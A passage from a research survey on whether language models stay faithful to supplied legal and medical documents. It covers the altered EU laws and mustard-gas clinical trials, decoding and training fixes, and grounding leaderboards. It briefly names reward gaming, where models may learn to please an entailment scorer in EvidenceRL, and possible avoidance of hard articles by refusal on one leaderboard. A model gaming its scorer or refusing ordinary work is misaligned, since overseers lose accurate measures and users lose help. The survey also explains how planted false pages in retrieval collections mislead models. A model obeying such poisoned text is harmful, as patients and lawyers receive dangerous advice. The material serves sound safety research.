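GPT-5 was clearly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro at confirming an overruling, but its errors were worse. It answered "false" in 55 cases, contradicting the opinion, and "unknown" in three. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "false" in five cases and "unknown" in 131. A lawyer who reads "unknown" will probably check the opinion, while one who reads "false" may cite a precedent the court has overruled. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-5's overconfidence.

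Models made other kinds of error on the naming task. When asked what *Payne* overruled, one model named *South Carolina v. Gathers* but left out *Booth*. A model asked about *Garland v. Washington*, decided in 1914, named *Miles v. Graham*, a 1925 case that does not appear in the opinion. A reader who knew the dates could reject that answer without opening the opinion, because a 1914 decision cannot overrule a 1925 case.

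GPT-5 named the right cases for 82 percent of the overrulings since 1954 but only 35 percent of those before 1882. The researchers attribute the gap to the models' lack of training on older legal language. The models may also know famous modern cases from training and be able to answer without reading the opinion. The study didn't test the models without the text, so its results can't distinguish reading from recall. The earliest period has only 17 pairs, so 35 percent is six right answers. All five models were available by August 2025, and newer ones may do better.

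### Models that follow altered laws

Molfetta and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which a model trusts its input too much. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered without any documents, with the real legal texts, and with texts that another model had subtly altered. The alterations changed a date, a jurisdiction or the relationship between two laws so that a reader would reach the wrong answer. The researchers did the same with a set of medical exam questions. The table gives the accuracy of four of the seven models, measured against the real law or medicine:

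| Model | Law: no text | Law: real text | Law: altered text | Medicine: no text | Medicine: reliable text | Medicine: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

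A low score with altered text means the model followed its input, so by the definition of faithfulness these models did well. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the legal questions fell from 70.5 to 14.0 percent, so it must have given up a correct answer on at least 56 percent of them, even though the prompt explicitly allowed it to disregard text that seemed misleading.

It is hard to say what the models should have done. Nothing in the text of an EU regulation shows that a date has been altered, and laws do change after a model's training ends. A model that relied on its stored knowledge over the supplied text would avoid repeating the altered dates, but it would also miss genuine amendments.

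The accuracy figures don't consistently support the researchers' conclusion that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine. With altered text, four of the seven models scored lower in medicine than in law, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-3 14B in the table. The difference between the two fields comes mainly from the two GPT-OSS models, which resisted altered medical text much better than the others. Larger models did tend to score lower with altered legal text, possibly because they are better at following its reasoning to the wrong answer it was meant to suggest.

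### Clinical trials of mustard gas

Following a false document matters more when the document recommends a poison. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, built a dataset called MedCounterFact from 203 questions about real clinical trials. Each question asks whether, given the studies supplied, some outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The team replaced the name of the treatment throughout the question and the studies with one of four things:

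- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment for something else, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- a toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas or a toxic dose of cocaine

Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the largest Llama 3.1, answered the resulting 809 questions, with "uncertain" as an option. Without any studies, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the studies, they mostly gave the same answer as for the original drug, whether the new treatment was an invented word or a poison, and none refused to answer.

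Mo and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. When the models had the studies, up to 80 percent of their outputs about toxic substances did not indicate that anything was wrong. One model calculated the effect of a "ladder" on patients as if it were a drug. Another supposed that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, absorbable material. The models objected openly only occasionally, as when one questioned the reliability of an article about treating HIV with cocaine.

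Several remedies had little effect. Asking the model to act as an experienced clinician made no difference. A prompt that encouraged skepticism helped somewhat, but every model's rate of "uncertain" answers was at most 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the original ones. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for implausible evidence and passed its warnings to two small models, which then mentioned the problem more often in their reasoning but still tended to accept the studies.

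The researchers tracked how Qwen2.5-7B internally represented the word "toaster" as the false studies went on. After about six mentions, a probe classified "toaster" as a medical treatment. Random sentences containing the word, taken from other trials, didn't have this effect. This case study covers one word in one small model, but it suggests that repetition in a coherent text can quickly outweigh what a model has learned about an object.

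These results seem to conflict with those of Zahraei and colleagues, in whose tests models often softened or reversed false health claims. But the documents were different. FaithConflict stated a false claim as bluntly as possible, while MedCounterFact kept every detail of a real trial except one name. The question in MedCounterFact was also about what the studies showed, so "higher" is a correct answer if they report better results with mustard gas.

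"Uncertain" isn't clearly a better answer, because the false studies contain as much evidence as the real ones did. A doctor would probably want to hear that the studies report a benefit, but that mustard gas is a chemical weapon and something must be wrong with the text. The multiple-choice answers can't express all of that, so the strongest evidence against the models is the lack of warnings in their reasoning rather than their final answers.

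### Should a model correct its source?

The argument for strict reporting is that people use summaries to find out what a document contains. If a model silently corrects an error in its summary, the error remains in the record, and someone else may later rely on it to treat the patient.

Models can also be wrong about what needs correcting. Warfarin, a common blood thinner, was first sold as rat poison, and arsenic trioxide is a treatment for one type of leukemia. A model that rejected every trial of a poison would have rejected trials of both drugs. People run trials and write systematic reviews because existing beliefs may be mistaken, so a summary that agrees only with existing beliefs defeats their purpose.

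The argument is even stronger in law in one respect, because a court's decision is whatever its text states, and no outside fact can change the holding. A lawyer who thinks the decision was wrong still has to report it accurately before arguing against it. But a lawyer who wants to know the current law needs more than an accurate report, because a later case may have overruled the decision.

The argument for correction is based on who reads the answer and how the model got the document. Mo and colleagues note that laypeople increasingly ask language models about their health. Many of them won't open the underlying studies, and in a system with retrieval they may not even have chosen the documents. If the search returns a corrupted or malicious page, a model that is strictly faithful to it will pass its advice on to the patient. A doctor who read that a toxic dose of cocaine helps with HIV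 wouldn't simply repeat it. Mo and colleagues argue that current models set almost no limit on what they accept, though they don't claim that models should question every unusual source.

Both arguments are reasonable, partly because they apply to different requests. "What does this study report?" is a question about the document, while "Should I take this?" is about the world. A model will distort the record if it answers the first question with what is true in the world instead of what the study says. Answering the second by only repeating the study may endanger people.

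In most cases, the model can satisfy both sides by reporting the source accurately and stating its doubt separately, which Zahraei and colleagues call a transparent disclaimer. For the altered trials, this could read: "The studies report better outcomes with mustard gas. Mustard gas is a chemical weapon, so the text is probably corrupted. Do not use it." The reader learns what the document contains and why not to trust it, and nobody has to decide in advance whether the model or the document is right.

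In Luo and colleagues' tests, models gave far fewer warnings as the false documents became more plausible. A wrong dose or a missing "no" looks like any other entry in a record, so models are least likely to warn about the ordinary errors that harm patients.

Too many warnings would cause a different problem. Weng and colleagues mention the "cry-wolf" effect, in which clinicians lose trust in an alert system when up to 40 percent of the highlighted terms are false alarms. If a model flagged the record of every patient who takes metformin without having diabetes, doctors would soon stop reading its warnings.

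The output format also needs room for a separate warning. Burford and colleagues asked for a table that listed each patient's helmet use as worn, not worn or unknown. A model that suspected an error in a note could only choose one of the three, so whoever analyzed the table would never see the suspicion. A medical database would need one field for what the record states and another for any doubt about it.

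## Decoding, training and checking methods that keep answers to the source

Developers can try to prevent overrides by changing the prompt, the way the model picks each token, or the model's training, or by checking the answer afterwards. People usually try changing the prompt first because anyone can do it.

### Instructions to use only the text

Telling models to use only the text has had mixed results. It clearly helped in Li and colleagues' summaries, in Jeripity Venkata's test and, for GPT-4o, on FaithConflict. Adding an extra instruction of this kind did not help Kochelka and colleagues' models, and GPT-4o often departed from FaithEval's false passages despite being told to use only the text.

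Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, told six small open models to follow the passage even if it contradicted what they knew. Compared with a plain instruction to use the passage, this raised the average score from 56.9 to 60.3 on passages with swapped names and from 63.6 to 64.8 on FaithEval's passages containing false science.

Strict prompts can also make a model miss facts that are in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into very long texts based on Balzac's novels and gave four models quizzes of 30 questions. Some answers were stated in the text, some followed from it, and some were absent. The standard prompt told the model to infer an answer if the text didn't state one. The stricter prompt added that the model should answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the text didn't even imply the answer,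 and it ended with "Don't make it up." These are the results at each model's maximum input length:

| Model | Stated facts found, standard prompt | Stated facts found, strict prompt | Absent facts recognized, standard prompt | Absent facts recognized, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 67% | 78% | 77% |
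| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 97% | 84% | 87% |

Only GPT-5-mini's score fell much, and the drop was smaller across all text lengths, from 96.4 to 90.3 percent. Its gain on absent facts doesn't prove that it read more carefully. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model that answered "not mentioned" to everything would recognize every absent fact. The standard prompt never offered "not mentioned" as an answer, so some of the gain may come from allowing it.

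GPT-5-mini answered all 30 questions in a single reply, so a few replies in which it gave up on the whole quiz could account for much of the loss. In one arrangement, with the facts clustered near the middle of the text, it found 60 percent of stated facts with the standard prompt and none with the strict one, but that comparison used only one quiz per prompt.

With a medical record, this kind of caution could turn "no history of diabetes" into "not mentioned".

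### Adding the document's effect twice

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed *context-aware decoding*, which changes the logits instead of the prompt. For every token, the model runs once with the document and the question, and once with the question alone. The method then combines the two logits:

final logit = (1 + a) × logit with the document − a × logit without it

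The number a sets the strength, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In this invented example, a model reads a note that denies diabetes and must say whether the patient has it:

| Answer | Logit with the note | Logit without the note | Final logit with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2 × 2.4 − 2.5 = 2.3 |
| "no" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |

The note raised "no" by 1.5 and lowered "yes" by 0.1, but "yes" started so far ahead that it would still be more likely under ordinary decoding. Context-aware decoding adds the note's effect a second time, which makes "no" about 3.3 times as likely as "yes". Any value of a above 0.25 would have put "no" ahead. ALiT, the training method that enlarges the effect of a "not", works on a similar principle.

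Both methods depend on the input shifting the model toward the right answer, and for the diabetes summary it might not. The word "metformin" in the note makes "diabetic" more likely. For example, if the logit of "diabetic" is 3.0 with the note and 0.5 without it, while "woman" has 2.5 and 2.0, then with a = 1 the final logits are 5.5 for "diabetic" and 3.0 for "woman". This makes the error much more likely. Removing the whole note measures the effect of everything in it, including the drug. A better comparison for this case would remove only the "no", but none of the decoding studies described here tested denials in records.

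With a = 1, the method raised the accuracy of LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, from 9.6 to 37.7 percent on passages with swapped names, the case it was meant for. FLAN-T5 11B, which Google had trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0 to 77.1 percent, and its accuracy fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent on unaltered passages. Shi and colleagues attribute that drop to FLAN-T5's earlier training on the unaltered questions.

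Newer models show a similar loss. In tests by Lee and colleagues, context-aware decoding raised the average score on false passages by 7.8 points but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary ones. On ordinary passages, it turned 7.1 percent of the models' correct answers into wrong ones. One question asked when the US hockey team won the Olympics, and the passage gave 1960 and 1980. Llama 3.1 8B answered "1960" under ordinary decoding and "not provided" under context-aware decoding. The method favors tokens whose scores the passage raises. The model presumably knew the year already, so the passage hardly raised the score of "1960".

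### Protecting answers that were already right

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, found the same problem in several variants of the method. A passage named Michael Gambon as the actor who took over the role of Dumbledore, and the model had known this without the passage. Context-aware decoding and two variants all changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. To prevent such errors, Tao and Agrawal choose between three options at each token:

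1. If the predictions with and without the document nearly agree, and the model is confident without it, they use the prediction without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the model is confident with the document, they use that prediction.
3. If neither condition holds, they use a variant of context-aware decoding.

The first rule could discard denials. Zhou and colleagues found that a "not" often changes a model's scores only slightly, and the rule could treat such a small change as a sign that the document adds nothing.

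Lee and colleagues compare the model's original scores with its scores on two altered inputs. The first replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. The second keeps the instruction but replaces the passage with an unrelated one. The method adds both differences to the original scores, weighting the instruction difference by 1 and the passage difference by 0.5. Changing the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge, so the method can amplify that difference without doing much harm on other passages.

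| Decoding method | Score on false passages | Score on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Two comparisons | 67.4 | 75.5 |

The two comparisons lost very little on false passages and avoided the loss on ordinary ones, although they still turned 3.7 percent of right answers wrong on the ordinary passages. In the same study, Tao and Agrawal's method averaged only about 0.2 points above ordinary decoding across the two groups. However, these tests hardly measure what that method is meant to do, which is to protect correct answers from irrelevant or misleading passages.

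The extra runs make these methods slow. Context-aware decoding needs two runs per token, and the two comparisons took 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding. The methods also need the model's logits, which many commercial services don't provide, so Tao and Agrawal couldn't test theirs on GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2.

### Raising the scores of words in the document

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, avoid most of the extra computing by directly raising the logits of tokens that appear in the document. They took the idea from watermarking, in which developers nudge a model toward certain tokens so that a program can later recognize its text. The method has three versions, each more selective than the one before:

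1. *Static boosting* adds the same fixed amount to the logit of every token that appears in the document.
2. *Context-aware boosting* adjusts that amount to the document's influence. Before the answer begins, it compares the model's predictions with and without the document and expresses the difference as a number D between 0 and 1. The boost is then minimum + (maximum − minimum) × D.
3. *Token-aware boosting* gives more of the boost to tokens that seem relevant. Relevance depends 60 percent on how much attention the model is paying to the token and 40 percent on how similar the token's meaning is to the rest of the document.

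For example, if the minimum is 1, the maximum is 5 and D is 0.5, context-aware boosting adds 3 to every token in the document. Token-aware boosting adds 6 to a token with twice the average relevance and 1.5 to one with half the average.

The results are for Llama 3 8B. The first two columns give an automatic score for the factual consistency of news summaries, and the third gives accuracy on passages with swapped names. Adaptive context-aware decoding changes the value of a according to how much the document alters the predictions.

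| Method | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | BBC summaries | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 94.6 | 45.8 | 58.5% |
| Adaptive context-aware decoding | 87.7 | 42.8 | 86.5% |
| Static boosting | 95.2 | 66.3 | 34.9% |
| Context-aware boosting | 97.2 | 66.9 | 34.9% |
| Token-aware boosting | 94.3 | 55.3 | 32.4% |

Boosting did well on summaries, but it did far worse than the older methods when the passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge. It raises the score of the substitute name in the passage without lowering that of the memorized name, so the model may still output the memorized one. The main results also leave out ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much boosting improves on it.

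Three human annotators gave token-aware boosting 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.03 for the adaptive method and 3.82 for context-aware decoding. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the table because half of the rated examples came from the swapped-name test, where boosting had the lowest accuracy.

Boosting also acts on individual words rather than whole statements. "No" and "diabetes" both appear in the clinical note, so both become more likely. The false phrase "history of diabetes" is therefore boosted nearly as much as the true phrase "no history of diabetes". Attention and similarity of meaning don't indicate whether the document affirms or denies something.

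The static version adds an estimated 0.002 percent more computation per token. All three versions need access to the logits, and the token-aware version also needs the model's attention scores.

### Rewarding answers that the evidence supports

Training can change a model's habits without slowing down every answer. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, used reinforcement learning on two tasks, diagnosing heart conditions from hospital records and answering bar exam questions with a relevant legal passage. For each case, the model writes several answers and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The score, or reward, has three parts:

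reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

The format score is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. Correctness is the share of the model's diagnoses that match the real ones or, on legal questions, whether the model chose the right option. Grounding measures whether the evidence supports the model's reasoning, and it counts double.

The team measured grounding with an *entailment model*, which estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. The model compared the reasoning with each section of the record, and the team subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of support. They kept the result furthest from zero and rescaled it from [−1, 1] to [0, 1].

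Suppose an answer has the right format, two of its five diagnoses are correct, and the strongest result is 0.6, which rescales to a grounding score of 0.8. The reward is 1 + 0.4 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.0. If the strongest result were −0.6, the grounding score would be 0.2 and the reward would be 1.8.

Keeping only the strongest result can reward the model for a diagnosis that the record explicitly contradicts. If the medication list supports diabetes with a result of 0.9 and the patient's history contradicts it with −0.8, the program keeps 0.9 and the model receives a high reward.

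The table shows the share of answers in three categories before and after training:

| Model and task | Right and supported | Right but contradicted | Wrong and contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medicine | 31.8% → 61.6% | 6.2% → 3.4% | 11.6% → 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, medicine | 31.0% → 38.0% | 14.3% → 10.3% | 14.4% → 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 18.8% → 41.0% | 12.8% → 4.3% | 10.3% → 6.0% |

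The gains are large for the Llama models and modest for Gemma. In law, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 57.3 to 60.7 percent, well within the margin of error, so the training changed the model's reasoning more than its answers.

The same entailment model provided both the reward and the grounding results in the table, so the language models may have learned to write in a way that it scores highly. Tamo and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the medical answers with a different entailment model. Under the new scoring, the share of wrong and contradicted answers fell by at most 1.8 points, compared with up to 13.4 under the original. The share of right and supported answers rose by 1 to 16 points, compared with 5 to 30. The second model had no medical training, which may explain some of the difference, but the smaller gains are the safer estimate.

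The grounding reward also lowered accuracy somewhat. Llama 3.2 3B's F1 score for diagnosis was 37.0 before training, 57.5 after training without the grounding reward and 54.5 with it. Training takes more computing than ordinary fine-tuning because the model must write several answers for each case and the program must score them, but the finished model runs as fast as before.

### Training on sentences with the "not" reversed

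*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) targets negation, which EvidenceRL doesn't, using two training tasks that need no human labels. In the first, the model is given a sentence from Wikipedia and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. In the second, it is given two sentences and predicts whether the second is the original next sentence or that sentence with its polarity reversed. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", "It didn't display any images" fits and "It displayed some images" doesn't.

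The researchers first tried to reverse the meaning of the sentences with GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the models kept making other changes that preserved it. The researchers suspect that the models tended to avoid writing false statements about the world, which would be an example of the override this report describes. They used a program with grammar rules instead, and 96 of the 100 reversed sentences they checked were right.

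The team trained BERT and RoBERTa, two small older models, and tested them on CONDAQA, the set of questions about Wikipedia passages that each come in four versions. The larger RoBERTa got all four versions right 34.8 percent of the time, up from 29.6 percent, and the smaller one improved from 2.4 to 17.6 percent. Both stayed far below human performance. Neither model writes text like a chatbot, so the results don't show whether the exercises would help a chatbot write more faithful summaries. The method needs little training, at most a million pairs of sentences, but it requires access to the model's weights.

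Such small models matter more as checkers, because developers can train them to judge entailment. The larger RoBERTa correctly judged 93.1 percent of pairs from a standard entailment test, but only 56.0 percent of pairs in which researchers had added a negation to one or both sentences. The exercises raised the second score to 56.5 percent at best.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A checker can split an answer into separate claims and compare each with the source. An entailment model or a model judge then decides whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. For the summary "34-year-old diabetic woman on metformin with a three-day cough", the results should be:

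| Claim | Relevant text in the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is a 34-year-old woman. | "Woman, 34" | Supported |
| She has had a cough for three days. | "three days of cough" | Supported |
| She takes metformin. | "Takes metformin" | Supported |
| She is diabetic. | "No history of diabetes" | Contradicted |

Most of the summary is right, so a single score for the whole text could easily hide the error. Separate verdicts reveal the contradiction and show the doctor which line of the note to read.

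The last verdict depends on the word "no". A checker that misses it will find diabetes in both texts and mark the claim as supported. Suppose a set of summaries contains ten invented details and ten reversed denials, and the checker catches nine of the inventions but only five of the reversals. The reader sees fewer errors, but five of the six that remain are reversals, which contradict the record, and the checker has approved the summaries. The small detectors tested on NegHalu erred the other way, flagging many correct denials.

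The splitting step can introduce errors. If it divides "no fever or cough" into "no fever" and "cough", the second claim is false even though the original sentence was right. Checking the answer's claims also can't reveal what the answer left out. To find a missing denial, the checker has to list the important facts in the source and look for each one in the answer. Both checks add a model call for every claim or fact, unless the checker handles several at once.

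Asking the original model to correct itself takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, asked older open models to rewrite their answers and fix any factual errors. This removed some errors but sometimes added new ones. Asking for factual corrections also encourages the model to rely on stored knowledge, so it could rewrite a faithful report of a false document to match that knowledge instead.

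### What grounding leaderboards measure

Several public leaderboards rank models by how well they keep to supplied documents. In the best known, run by the AI company Vectara, each model summarizes the same articles, and an automatic detector judges whether each summary is consistent with its article. According to a copy of the list on Ecosyste.ms, the best models had hallucination rates below 1 percent in August 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 0.8 percent.

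Researchers from Vectara and several universities discuss the detector's limits in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) and offer an alternative called FaithJudge, a judge model that is given annotated examples of errors. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives o3-mini-high an error rate of 12.5 percent, about 16 times as high as on Vectara's list. The tasks also differ, so the detector can't explain all of the gap, but the rate below 1 percent on Vectara's list clearly didn't mean that the model had almost stopped making such errors.

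Vectara has since moved to a harder set of articles, which it doesn't publish. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* lists these scores from the new set:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |

Google runs a separate set of tests called FACTS, one of which measures whether long answers stay grounded in a document. Gemini 3 Pro led the overall ranking in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) and scored 69.0 percent on the grounding test. This score can't be compared with Vectara's error rates because the tasks and judges are different.

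None of these headline figures separates a reversed fact from a harmless addition. A summary that turns "no fracture" into "fracture" can count the same as one that adds a correct date. A hallucination rate also doesn't measure omissions, so a model can improve its score by writing shorter summaries with fewer claims. On Vectara's older list, average summary length ranged from about 62 to 87 words among the top five models alone. Refusals can also affect the rate. Kimi K2 answered only 89.5 percent of the requests on that list, and it may have declined the hardest articles.

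The detector's errors also affect the ranking, because the leaderboard counts a summary as faithful if the detector misses a reversed denial. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from a small test that pairs its own notes with copies that leave out the "no".

### The risk of trusting a false document

Most of the decoding studies measure success by how often a model repeats a false claim from a passage. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the passage names Paige O'Hara as the actor who played Captain Phasma in a *Star Wars* film. Ordinary decoding gives the real actor, Gwendoline Christie, while both context-aware decoding and the two-comparison method answer "Paige O'Hara". That answer is faithful to the passage, but it would misinform a user who wanted to know who played the part.

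The same applies to training, where EvidenceRL's grounding reward favors a diagnosis that the record supports even if the record is wrong. Giving the model more text doesn't necessarily help either. Varshney and colleagues asked Llama 2 to complete false statements such as "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because". Adding relevant web search results made the model more likely to accept the false statement and invent a reason for it.

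Models already accepted most of the altered drug trials in MedCounterFact without any of these methods. Making them rely more on their input would make it easier for someone to mislead them by planting a false page in a collection that a retrieval system searches. A claim-by-claim check wouldn't catch the planted claim, because the source contains it. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that systems check passages from outside sources before using their decoding method. That check has to compare the passage with other evidence, so it needs knowledge from outside the passage, which the decoding method is designed to suppress.
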